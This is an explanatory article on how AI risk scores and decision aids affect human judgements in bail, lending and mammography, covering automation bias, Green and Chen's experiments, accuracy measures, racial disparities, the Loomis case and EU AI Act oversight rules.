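# How AI decision aids change human decisions in bail, lending and medicine

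## What AI decision aids do and what errors people make with them

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a prediction or recommendation while the person makes the final decision. Judges consult decision aids when deciding on bail, loan officers when approving credit, and radiologists when reading scans. Institutions keep a person in charge partly because every model makes mistakes, and they expect someone who knows the case to notice them. Psychologists began testing that expectation in the 1990s with pilots and students in flight simulations, and later researchers tested it in courts, banks and hospitals.

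Many aids in courts and lending are risk assessments, models that estimate the probability of a bad outcome, such as a missed court date or a loan default. The number the model produces is called a risk score.

### Three decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit a crime if released. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen built a risk assessment similar to those US courts use, based on the records of 47,141 felony defendants from large counties. The model uses five facts: age, type of offence, number of prior arrests, number of prior convictions, and whether the defendant has missed a court date before. It estimates the probability that the defendant, if released, will miss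 court or be arrested again before trial. A judge with such a tool might see "40%" beside the file of a 24-year-old facing a drug charge. The judge also hears the lawyers and sees the defendant, and must decide how much risk justifies jail, because the tool only estimates the risk.

Green and Chen left race and gender out of the model, as developers commonly do. A judge sees both, so the judge and the model work from different information. The records also include only defendants who were released before trial, because someone in jail has no opportunity to miss court. They therefore contain no outcomes for the people whom judges thought too risky to release.

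A lender's decision is similar. Green and Chen's second model is based on 206,913 loans that Lending Club issued in 2015, about a quarter of which were not repaid. It estimates the probability of default from the applicant's annual income, credit score and home ownership, and the loan's size, interest rate, monthly instalment and length in months. The loan officer sees this estimate and then approves or refuses the application. The officer may also know things that the seven inputs leave out, such as that the applicant's job ends next month.

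When a radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, the model analyses the image itself instead of a short list of facts. Depending on the product, it marks a suspicious spot or displays a score for how likely the image is to show cancer. The radiologist then decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. The radiologist can examine the marked spot and form an opinion of it, whereas a judge deciding bail can't check a prediction about what a defendant will do. But the model may also leave a tumour unmarked, and then the radiologist has no prompt to look twice.

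### The errors and their names

A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice, as when a radiologist calls a healthy patient back for more tests because the model marked a harmless shadow. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Both can come from automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Researchers disagree about which errors should be called automation bias.

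People can err by accepting an aid's advice when it is wrong, which is called over-reliance, or by rejecting it when it is right, which is called under-reliance. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and linked it to failures of monitoring. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) are wary of the term "over-reliance" because it can suggest a fault in the user that training would fix, when the causes are more varied. One cause of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, which means discounting advice because it comes from an algorithm. Green and Chen cite experiments in which people forgave errors by other people more readily than errors by algorithms. An override, which is a human decision that departs from the aid's recommendation, may therefore either correct the model or discard good advice.

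A person who rejects all of an aid's advice gains nothing from it, but accepting all of it means repeating all of the aid's mistakes. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means relying on the aid more where it is more accurate. Green and Chen argue that responsible use requires this, along with the ability to judge one's own accuracy and the model's. This is hard to do. If a loan model did well on salaried applicants and badly on the self-employed, the loan officer would have to discover this and rely on the model less for the self-employed, often without learning how any particular loan turned out until years later.

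Showing that an aid caused an error also requires a comparison, because a radiologist who misses a tumour that the model missed might have missed it anyway. Researchers therefore need an unaided baseline, which measures how well the same kind of person does on the same cases without advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) obtained this baseline by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with a model's estimate in view. They counted an error as automation bias only if the expert had been right alone and then gave way to wrong advice. The rate of automation bias was about 7%, even though the experts as a group did better with the model than without it.

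### Where the concept came from

Airlines automated cockpits largely to reduce human error, but the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka suspected that the new equipment would also cause errors. They and their colleagues had pilots of "glass cockpits", which show flight data on screens, fly scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. They used "automation bias" to describe the errors people make when they rely on automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information. Other researchers were meanwhile studying complacency, in which people monitoring a machine become less attentive. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on both problems and proposed a single model that explains them through attention. They found complacency when operators had several tasks at once and the manual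 tasks competed with the automated one for attention.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which people made many errors of both kinds. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Over the session, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong prompt on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

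Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong prompts, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They made these errors without trusting the aid blindly, since they later estimated its reliability at about 82%, below the true figure of 94%.

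The aid nevertheless improved the total. Aided students responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events and unaided students to 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the aided group scored 83.03 and the unaided group 71.85. Subtracting these scores from the totals shows that, on the twelve events where the aid failed, aided students got between five and six right and unaided students got almost all twelve right. An institution that looked only at the total would call the aid a success. Whether that is correct depends on how much harm the twelve failures do, because one failure in a cockpit or a cancer clinic can outweigh many small gains.

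### How researchers measure accuracy

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a model ranks people. For bail, it is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who went on to violate the terms of release than to a randomly chosen one who did not. Random guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. Green and Chen's loan model reached 0.71 and their bail model 0.66, which means the bail model puts about one in three pairs of defendants like these in the wrong order. Green and Chen report that the bail model is about as accurate as COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, two tools used in American courts, so judges who consult those tools also have many errors to catch.

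A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 30% of defendants with a score of 30% commit a violation. A model can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. It can also be well calibrated but useless for telling people apart. In Green and Chen's data, 29.8% of defendants violated the terms of release, so a model that gave every defendant a probability of 29.8% would be perfectly calibrated. "Calibrated reliance" refers instead to how a person uses the model.

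The false positive rate is the share of people without the bad outcome whom the model still scores above the cut-off for high risk. False positives include defendants scored as high risk who would have stayed out of trouble, and patients without cancer whose scans the model marked. The rate matters in arguments about race because a model can be well calibrated for two groups and still wrongly flag members of one far more often. Suppose a model gives each defendant a score of either 20% or 60%, and both figures are exactly right.

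- In group A, 50 people out of 100 get the high score. Of these, 20 will commit no violation, and neither will 40 of the 50 with the low score. The model has flagged 20 of 60 harmless people, a false positive rate of 33%.
- In group B, only 20 people out of 100 get the high score. The same arithmetic gives 8 of 72, or 11%.

The gap arises because group A has a higher overall rate of violations, 40% compared with 28%. Adjusting the probabilities can't remove the gap without making them inaccurate for at least one group.

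When experimenters ask people for probabilities, they need a way to grade the answers. Green and Chen paid participants by the Brier reward, which is one minus the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, with the outcome set at 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. For a prediction of 30% and a defendant who commits no violation, the reward is

1 − (0.3 − 0)² = 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

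If the defendant does commit one, the same prediction earns 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. A prediction of 50% earns 0.75 either way. The point of squaring the gap is that honesty then pays best. If someone believes the probability is q and states p, the reward they can expect is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²,

which is highest when p equals q. The formula also explains why scores in these experiments lie so close together. Of the 300 defendants whose profiles Green and Chen used, 32.3% committed a violation, so a participant who ignored every profile and answered 30% each time would average about 0.78 over the whole set. Differences in the second decimal place are therefore worth attention.

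### Rules that depend on the human check

The leading American case on risk scores, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Supreme Court of Wisconsin, 2016), concerns sentencing rather than bail. Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. He challenged his sentence after the trial judge consulted COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool. Its developer, Northpointe, keeps the weighting of the factors secret. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited the rating as one reason for ruling out probation.

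The justices upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the tool. A judge may consider the score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a score must carry written cautions. One is that scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot single out a high-risk individual. Another concerns race, and here the justices cited an analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputes that analysis.

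The Supreme Court of Wisconsin left the rest to judges' discretion. It noted that the state's corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases, and it expected judges to be equally ready to set a score aside. This assumes that judges who have read the cautions can give a score its proper weight and can tell afterwards how much it influenced them. At a later hearing, the trial judge said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that the score had little or no effect. The judge may well have been right, but a single case cannot show this, because nobody can observe the sentence the same judge would have passed without seeing the score. An experiment can come closer by showing the score to some people and withholding it from others.

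*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission consolidated text, 2026) requires companies to build AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively and can disregard, override or reverse their output. Under paragraph 4(b), these overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term from psychology that the Act defines as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically.

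The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Article 14 will therefore apply to a lender's credit model about eight months before it applies to a radiologist's image reader. Tools that help judges interpret facts and apply the law fall under the earlier date, but the examples in the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* are mostly drafting and legal research tools and do not include a bail score.

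Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), doubt that the awareness requirement will achieve much. They argue that the Act places the duty mainly on the companies that supply the systems, and so does too little about causes in an aid's design and the setting in which people use it. They also expect a duty about awareness to be hard to enforce. The students in Skitka's study give some support to the first objection, because they followed most of the aid's wrong prompts even though they had been told beforehand that the aid could be wrong and the gauges could not.

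## How people combine a risk score with their own estimate

The prompts in Skitka's flight simulations were either right or wrong, and students either followed them or did not. A risk score is a probability, so people can also move their own estimate part of the way towards it. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) measured how far people move and whether their estimates improve. They ran this experiment, which covered only bail, in June 2018, nine months before the one that also covered loans.

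### The experiment

Green and Chen recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They had 554 participants after removing those who failed an attention check or needed more than three tries at a comprehension test. About two-thirds had a college degree and four in five were white. Participants rated their familiarity with the criminal justice system at 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5.

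Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants, drawn at random from a pool of 500 real cases. They estimated, in steps of ten percentage points, the chance that each defendant, if released, would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Each profile gave the five facts the model used, plus race and gender. A control group of 250 people saw only the profiles. The other 304 also saw the model's score, rounded to the nearest 10%.

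The model was built from the same court records as the later one and had an AUC of 0.67. Its scores ranged from 10% to 60% and were well calibrated for both races.

Participants received $2 plus up to 8 cents for each estimate, in proportion to its Brier reward. The incentive to be accurate was weak, since the average control group member would have gained about ten cents if they could have replaced all 25 answers with the model's.

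### Measuring influence

No participant judged the same defendant both with and without the score, so Green and Chen compared the averages of the two groups. For each defendant they calculated

I = (t − c) / (r − c),

where c is the control group's average estimate, t is the average estimate of the people who saw the score, and r is the score. Suppose the control group puts a defendant's risk at 30%, the score is 50%, and the people who see it answer 42% on average. Then

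I = (42 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 12 / 20 = 0.6.

The same formula is a weighted average, t = (1 − I)c + Ir. In the example, the unaided estimate has a weight of 0.4 and the score has a weight of 0.6, which again gives 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50 = 42.

Influence can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the people who saw the score had moved away from it, to 25%, influence would be −0.25, and if they had gone past it, to 55%, influence would be 1.25. The ratio also becomes erratic when the score is close to the control average, because the denominator is then close to zero. Green and Chen therefore left out 112 defendants for whom the two were less than five points apart.

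The score's average influence across the remaining defendants was 0.61, so participants gave it more weight than their own judgement. That average could result from every participant moving 61% of the way towards the score, or from about six in ten copying it and the rest ignoring it. Participants gave exactly the model's number in 40.8% of their estimates, which suggests a good deal of copying, although some would have chosen that number anyway.

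People also give weights of about this size to advice other than risk scores, including advice from humans. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which the estimated weights were 0.65 on a recommendation from a company's AI, 0.55 on one from a personal AI and 0.55 on one from a human expert. The margins of error for the two AI figures were wide.

The procedure seems to matter more. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, repeated the bail task with new participants, who all gave their own estimate first. Average influence was 0.32 in the group that then saw the score for every defendant, and between 0.77 and 0.81 in three groups that saw it for only some defendants. Noti and Chen suspect that people get used to advice they see constantly and value it more when it is scarce. The 0.32 may also be low partly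 because of how influence is measured. The formula counts only movement after the first estimate, so it misses that people who saw a score after every case learned to give first estimates that resembled the model's. For example, they almost stopped answering 0%, which the model never gave and which made up about a tenth of the estimates from people working without advice.

Green and Chen also asked participants how much the score had affected them, and their answers generally tracked the measured influence. This gives some support to the trial judge in *Loomis*, who was confident about what the COMPAS score had contributed to the sentence. However, the participants could not tell how accurate the model was.

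### Accuracy with and without the score

Seeing the score made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the model. Green and Chen found the same pattern in their second experiment, for loans as well as bail. The table shows average Brier rewards.

| Task | People alone | People who saw the score | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, 2018 | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Bail, 2019 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.803 |
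| Loans, 2019 | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

In the 2018 experiment, the score closed about 59% of the gap between unaided people and the model. It closed less of the gap in false positive rates. If an estimate of 50% or more counts as predicting a violation, the false positive rate was 17.7% for people alone, 14.8% for people with the score and 10.1% for the model. Of the 304 people who saw the score, 195 did worse than the model on their own 25 defendants, 37 did equally well and 72 did better. Some of those 72 probably did better by chance, because each person judged so few cases.

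Answering 30% every time would have earned a reward of about 0.79 in the 2018 pool, slightly more than people earned there with the model's help. Unaided participants often set the risk far too high. Where their average estimate was above the score, the gap was 25 points. Much of the score's benefit may therefore have come from lowering inflated estimates, and less from showing which defendants were riskier than others.

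### Why departures from the score cost accuracy

People who saw the score went above it in 26.9% of their estimates and below it in 32.3%. Green and Chen conclude that these departures tended to make the estimates less accurate. Even so, most individual departures may not have been mistakes. Noti and Chen reanalyzed the control group's data and found that the model's estimate was strictly closer to the outcome than the person's in only 33.3% of cases. In the other two-thirds, the unaided person did at least as well, yet unaided people earned less overall.

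A participant can beat the model on most defendants and still have a lower average reward, because the Brier reward penalizes large errors heavily. Suppose a score of 30% is exactly right for a certain kind of defendant, and a participant answers 10% instead. Seven in ten of these defendants commit no violation, and for each of them the participant's reward is 0.99 and the model's is 0.91. For each of the other three, the participant's reward is 0.19 and the model's is 0.51. The participant therefore averages 0.75 and the model 0.79. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the participant's 20-point departure from the correct score (0.2²).

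People who depart from a well-calibrated score improve accuracy on average only if they know something relevant that the score leaves out. The only facts participants had that the score left out were race and gender. Race could not help them much, because black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to commit a violation. Participants mostly reweighed the five facts already in the model, and did so less well than the model had.

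Judges see information that the profiles in the experiment left out. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) divide this extra information into two kinds. Some is informative but missing from the data, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and some is noise, such as a defendant's demeanour. Because the profiles contained neither kind, the results can't show whether judges' departures from the score would do better or worse.

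People with useful private information don't always use it well. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when their insight was less valuable.

In the exit survey, 156 of the people who had seen the score described how they used it. About half (79) started from the score and adjusted it. Another 58 formed their own view first and then took the score into account. Both groups averaged 0.79. Ten people said they had copied the score every time, and one explained, "It's probably smarter than I am". They averaged 0.81. The nine who ignored it averaged 0.77. The last two groups are too small to tell us much, and nobody checked whether people had done what they described. But we would expect this ranking if participants had little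 to add to the model.

### Disparate interactions

Disparate interactions are differences by race in how people respond to the same model's predictions. Green and Chen looked for them in two ways, one for each of the two most common strategies for combining a score with one's own estimate. People who start from their own estimate may move it further toward the score for one race than for the other, and people who start from the score may adjust it upwards more often for one race.

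To test the first possibility, the researchers divided the defendants by whether the score was below or above the control group's average estimate. Scores below that average, which pulled estimates down, had almost the same influence for the two races (0.61 and 0.60). Scores above it had an influence of 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. If the control group put a black defendant and a white defendant both at 30%, and both had a score of 40%, then at these levels of influence people who saw the score would put the black defendant at 36.8% and the white defendant at 35.4%. The size of the disagreement with the model does not explain the difference, because scores above the control group's average exceeded it by an average of 11 points for both races.

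The second comparison used the score as the baseline. For black defendants, 30.0% of participants' estimates were above the score and 29.2% were below it. For white defendants, 22.0% were above it and 37.2% were below. Estimates matched the score equally often for both groups. On average, estimates were 2.4 points above the score for black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants.

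Both patterns put black defendants at a disadvantage, but only by about one to three points on a 100-point scale. In a courtroom, a difference that small would matter mainly for defendants near the level of risk at which a judge orders jail. For each race, the score still closed nearly 60% of the gap in average reward between unaided people and the model, and about 39% of the gap in false positives.

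People who saw the score still had a false positive rate of 18.3% for black defendants, double the 9.0% for white defendants. Differences in how people used the score for black and white defendants can explain only part of this gap, because unaided people and the model also made more false positive errors about black defendants. Recorded violations were somewhat more common among black defendants in this pool (31.4%, against 27.4% for white defendants), so even a well-calibrated model would be expected to show such a gap.

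People who use a model's score can pick up the model's pattern of errors. Noti and Chen's measure of racial disparity combined false positives that fall more on black defendants with missed violations that benefit white defendants. It was 0.094 for people without advice, 0.152 for people who saw the score after every first estimate, and highest for the model alone, even though the model did not use race. A score can therefore widen a racial gap in errors even if people respond to it the same way for black and white defendants.

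### Counting prior convictions twice

The score for a defendant with six prior convictions already reflects those convictions, so a participant who notices them and adds ten points to the score has counted them twice. Green and Chen found signs of this double counting. Participants were more likely to set their estimate above the score for defendants who were younger, faced a violent charge, had more prior arrests and convictions, or had missed a court date before, all of which the model had already used.

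Double counting these facts produces a racial gap because Black defendants in the pool had longer records on average. They had 4.2 prior arrests and 2.3 prior convictions, compared with 2.4 and 1.5 for white defendants, and 33.0% of them had missed court before, compared with 19.3%. After Green and Chen controlled for the facts in the profile, race had no significant relationship with departures, so the gap in departures seems to be an indirect effect of race. A participant who never looked at the defendant's race but always raised the risk estimate for a long record would have contributed to the gap.

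Part of the gap in influence appears to come from participants responding to race itself. When the score was above the unaided estimate, participants followed it further if the charge was violent or the defendant's record was longer, which again affects black defendants more. But they still followed it further for black defendants after Green and Chen had controlled for charge and record.

That conclusion depends on statistically adjusting data from real cases, in which race and criminal record are correlated. A cleaner test would show people profiles that differ only in the stated race.

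Telling people what a score already includes might reduce the gap if they are counting those facts twice, but not if they are responding directly to race. In their second experiment, Green and Chen showed some participants which facts had pushed the score notably up or down, partly to prevent double counting. On average, these participants still estimated higher risk than the score for black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

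### How far the finding holds

The first experiment provides only modest statistical evidence for the gap in influence. The difference between 0.68 and 0.54 has a p-value of 0.02 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.25, so the true gap could be tiny. The gap was significant only where the score was about ten points above the control average. In percentage points, the score raised estimates by 7.5 for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.076). Green and Chen obtained a much stronger result (p = 0.003) when they treated every estimate as a separate observation, but each participant supplied 25 of those estimates, so the test probably overstates the certainty of the result. In their favour, they predicted the direction of the effect before they ran the experiment.

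Later experiments make the gap in influence between black and white defendants more credible. The bail part of Green and Chen's second experiment had 1,156 participants and tested five ways of presenting the score. In all five, a score above the unaided estimate had more influence for black defendants, and the difference was significant in three. With the plain score, influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Noti and Chen also found a gap, of 0.35 against 0.27, in the group that saw the score after every first estimate, but not in two groups that saw it only when it was, or was likely to be, more accurate than the person's own estimate. The size of the gap clearly depends heavily on the set-up, so no single figure for it deserves much confidence.

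The racial gap in departures from the score has replicated less consistently. It appeared in all five conditions of the second experiment, although in one it just missed significance. Noti and Chen did not find it. Their participants went above the score on average for both races, slightly more so for white defendants.

None of the participants were judges. Green and Chen note that people with more expertise tend to take less advice, and they cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges thought a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. The average influence may therefore be lower than 0.61 in a courtroom. The racial gap could be larger there, since a judge sees a defendant's face and name, while the participants read only a single word indicating race. Long experience with one tool may also change how people use it, which a 20-minute task could not reveal. A later summary,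 *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020), describes such experiments as a way to diagnose problems that could arise in practice and says they cannot replace studies of actual use.

Results from studies outside the laboratory are mixed. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with child protection workers, found that access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. One explanation in the paper is that workers used the low score in place of a stereotype they might otherwise have relied on. For real courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 21 articles that found little evidence of racially disparate impact but also few high-quality studies.

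The findings are also limited because the 500 cases, like the court records they came from, include only people whom a judge had released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the selective label problem. If a judge sees ten men with identical profiles and jails four after hearing that they threatened a witness, the six who go free are probably safer than the ten were as a group. In the experiment, estimates are judged only against the outcomes of people like those six, so an estimate that was too high for them might have been about right for all ten. The same problem affects the model, because Green and Chen could check its calibration only for released defendants.

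To protect privacy, Green and Chen also included only defendants whose profiles matched those of at least two others in the records. This excluded the most unusual cases, where a model has the fewest similar people to learn from and where people might be most likely to be right when they disagree with the score.

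## Whether people can tell how accurate the model is

People who override a score improve on it only if they can tell where the model is likely to be wrong. Green and Chen tested this ability in their second experiment, which they ran in March 2019 with 1,156 people who judged bail cases and 732 who judged Lending Club loans. They started from three principles for people who make predictions with an algorithm's help:

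- Accuracy: people should predict better with the algorithm than they would without it.
- Reliability: people should judge their own performance and the algorithm's accurately, and adjust their use of the algorithm to its accuracy and errors.
- Fairness: people should respond to the algorithm without bias by race, gender or other sensitive attributes.

### Six ways to present a score

Each participant estimated the risk for 40 people, whom the software picked at random from a pool of 300. The pay was $2 plus up to five cents per case, in proportion to the Brier reward. Green and Chen randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions:

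- No score: participants saw only the profile.
- Score: they saw the profile and the model's estimate.
- Default: the answer form already contained the model's estimate, which participants could change. Some courts treat scores this way and require judges to justify an override.
- Estimate first: participants gave their own estimate, then saw the score and could revise.
- Explanation: participants saw the score and a list of the facts that had pushed it notably up or down.
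- Feedback: participants saw the score and, after each answer, learned what had actually happened in that case.

To compare the conditions, Green and Chen calculated how much of the gap between unaided people and the model each one closed:

gain = (S − B) / (M − B),

where S is the average Brier reward in the condition, B is the average for people who saw no score, and M is the model's average. A gain of 0 means that participants did no better than unaided people, and a gain of 1 means that they matched the model. For the estimate-first condition in the bail task,

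gain = (0.782 − 0.750) / (0.803 − 0.750) = 0.032 / 0.053 = 0.60.

The table shows the main results. Green and Chen calculated their gains from unrounded averages, so some differ slightly from gains calculated from the rounded rewards.

| Condition | Bail reward | Bail gain | Loan reward | Loan gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 |
| Score | 0.774 | 0.46 | 0.802 | 0.68 |
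| Estimate first | 0.782 | 0.60 | 0.813 | 0.82 |
| Feedback | 0.751 | 0.01 | 0.779 | 0.33 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 1 | 0.823 | 1 |

The default and explanation conditions also did better than showing no score, but neither differed significantly from showing the plain score. Green and Chen estimated that the difference between the best and worst presentations was equivalent to changing the model's reward by 3.4% in the bail task and 4.3% in the loan task.

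Estimating first worked best largely because it helped people learn what a sensible estimate looks like. In the bail task, the estimates participants gave before seeing a case's score already earned 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw a score. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came before the score appeared, and for loans the share was about three-quarters. Noti and Chen found a similar gain of about 0.61 when they repeated this condition with the same 300 defendants.

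Feedback produced the worst results because it led many participants to stop thinking in probabilities. A defendant either commits a violation or does not, so an estimate of 30% looks wrong either way. In the bail task, participants matched the score in 42.9% of their first answers but only 26.4% of later ones. Answers of 0% became 1.8 times as common after the first case in the bail task and 2.8 times as common in the loan task. For defendants with a true risk of 30%, always answering 0% earns an average of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for answering 30%.

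The same two conditions stood out on race. The racial gap in departures from the score was 2.3 percentage points with the plain score, 0.6 with estimating first and 4.1 with feedback. For scores above the unaided estimate, estimating first also reduced the gap in influence between black and white defendants from 0.38 with the plain score to 0.07. That drop may overstate the benefit of estimating first. In that condition, Green and Chen measured influence from each participant's own first estimate, so the measure leaves out any racial difference already in that estimate.

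### Confidence, ratings and reliance

At the end of each experiment, participants rated the algorithm's accuracy and their confidence in their own decisions, each from 1 to 5. Green and Chen compared these ratings with the Brier rewards of the participant and the model on the cases the participant saw.

In the first experiment, Green and Chen found that more confident participants did worse (p = 0.02), whether or not they had seen the score. Participants' ratings of the model had no significant relationship with its average reward on their 25 cases, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. They also could not tell how fair the model was, as their fairness ratings were unrelated to the gap between its false positive rates for the black and white defendants they had seen.

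The second experiment had two tasks, each with five conditions that included a score. Across these ten combinations, people's confidence had no significant relationship with their performance in eight and a negative one in two. Their ratings of the model's accuracy had no relationship with its actual reward in seven and a negative one in three.

Green and Chen also tested whether the score influenced people more in cases where it was more accurate. They found this in only one of ten tests, for loans with explanations (p = 0.006). If people's reliance on the score were unrelated to its accuracy, ten independent tests would still produce at least one result this strong about 6% of the time. In three of the bail conditions, including the one with feedback, the score had less influence where it was more accurate.

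Green and Chen conclude that participants could not judge the model's accuracy and did not adjust their reliance on the model to match it. They apply this finding to *Loomis*, where the Supreme Court of Wisconsin expected judges to use discretion with each COMPAS score. They argue that people do not reliably have the abilities this discretion requires.

Low self-knowledge may be partly due to the task. People who feel sure tend to answer close to 0% or 100%, and such answers greatly reduce the Brier reward when they are wrong. This could by itself produce a negative link between confidence and reward. In contrast, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that participants who were more confident in themselves gave more complete answers, with or without advice from an AI. Their confidence in the AI, however, was unrelated to how well they did.

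### How much accuracy there was to notice

Everyone who did the same task saw the same model. Its observed accuracy differed between participants only because they were given different cases, and a short calculation shows how much of that difference was due to chance.

Suppose the score is 30% and exactly right. The model earns 0.91 with a probability of 0.7 and 0.51 with a probability of 0.3, so the standard deviation of its reward on one case is

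(0.91 − 0.51) × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.40 × 0.458 ≈ 0.18.

The standard deviation of an average over 25 such cases is 0.183 / √25, or about 0.037. The model's overall average in the first experiment was 0.807, and 304 participants saw its scores. Among that many participants, the highest and lowest averages should fall almost three standard deviations from the overall average, at roughly 0.91 and 0.70. The observed range was 0.69 to 0.91, so chance accounts for nearly all of it. Participants at opposite ends of that range would have been right to give the model the same rating.

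Participants would have struggled to notice even a real decline. A fall of 0.02 in the average reward is what a model loses if its scores miss the true risk by about 14 points every time (0.14² ≈ 0.02). To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, at the usual 5% significance level, someone would need about

(2.8 × 0.183 / 0.02)² ≈ 650

cases with known outcomes. The 2.8 combines the margins for the two error rates (1.96 + 0.84). Participants had 25 cases in the first experiment and 40 in the second. Detecting a fall of 0.05, which would bring the bail model down to about the level of an unaided participant, would still take about 105 cases.

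Most participants never saw an outcome. In the second experiment, only the feedback group did, which was 210 of the 965 people who saw a score in the bail task and 113 of the 620 in the loan task. The others could not tell whether the model had, by chance, done unusually well or badly on the cases they saw.

Another problem with the tests of reliance is that the model's reward on a single case depends on the outcome, which nobody knows when making the estimate, and on how close the score is to 50%. A correct score of 10% earns 0.91 on average and a correct score of 50% earns 0.75, but the lower reward is no reason to follow the 50% score less. Participants who have no information beyond the model's do best by copying every score. The model's influence on them would then be 1 in every case, so it could not rise with the model's reward, and Green and Chen's test would record a failure to calibrate.

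Noti and Chen reanalyzed the estimate-first data and found that 36% of first estimates were strictly closer to the outcome than the score was. In 32% of those cases, participants made their estimate worse after seeing the score. As with the unaided estimates in the first experiment, coming closer to a single outcome does not make an estimate better than the score, so these figures don't by themselves show that participants abandoned good judgement.

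*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that researchers can't call decisions flawed if participants lacked the information to identify a good decision. Participants in Green and Chen's experiments did not have enough evidence to check the model, so by that standard the results do not show that they failed to check it. The results do show that participants often departed from the score without good reason to expect to do better. The finding about confidence is better supported than the finding about ratings because participants did differ in how well they predicted, although the luck of which cases they saw obscures those differences too.

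Green and Chen reasonably reply that real judges and lenders would not get immediate feedback on outcomes either. Their doubt about *Loomis* therefore still holds, but for a different reason. Even a careful judge can't discover from a few dozen cases that a score has become somewhat less accurate, but a court system can detect the change by pooling the outcomes of many hundreds of released defendants. A judge may still catch an error in a single file, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name. The experiments contained no errors of that kind, so we can't learn from them how often people would catch one.

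### Experiments that changed the model's accuracy

Other researchers have varied the accuracy itself, or what people are told about it. In an early study, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Participants gave an answer, saw the model's yes-or-no prediction, and could then change their answer. They did this for 40 cases, with no feedback on individual cases. After the first 20, they saw how many they and the model had got right.

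The first of their three experiments had 1,994 participants. Some read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large earlier set of cases, and others read nothing about its accuracy. All saw the same predictions. In the first half, people who had read 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than the others. Halfway through, a screen reported that the model had got 80% right. After that, the figure they had read at the start explained only 1.4% of the variation in switching, down from 6.1% in the first half. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

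The other two experiments varied the accuracy that people observed. The accuracy participants had read earlier, 60% or 90%, still mattered when the halfway screen showed 100%, but it no longer made a significant difference when the screen showed only 55%. In the third experiment, 1,042 people saw the model get 55%, 80% or 100% of its predictions right in the first half, and then everyone saw the same predictions in the second. Those who had seen a better record followed the model more, whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

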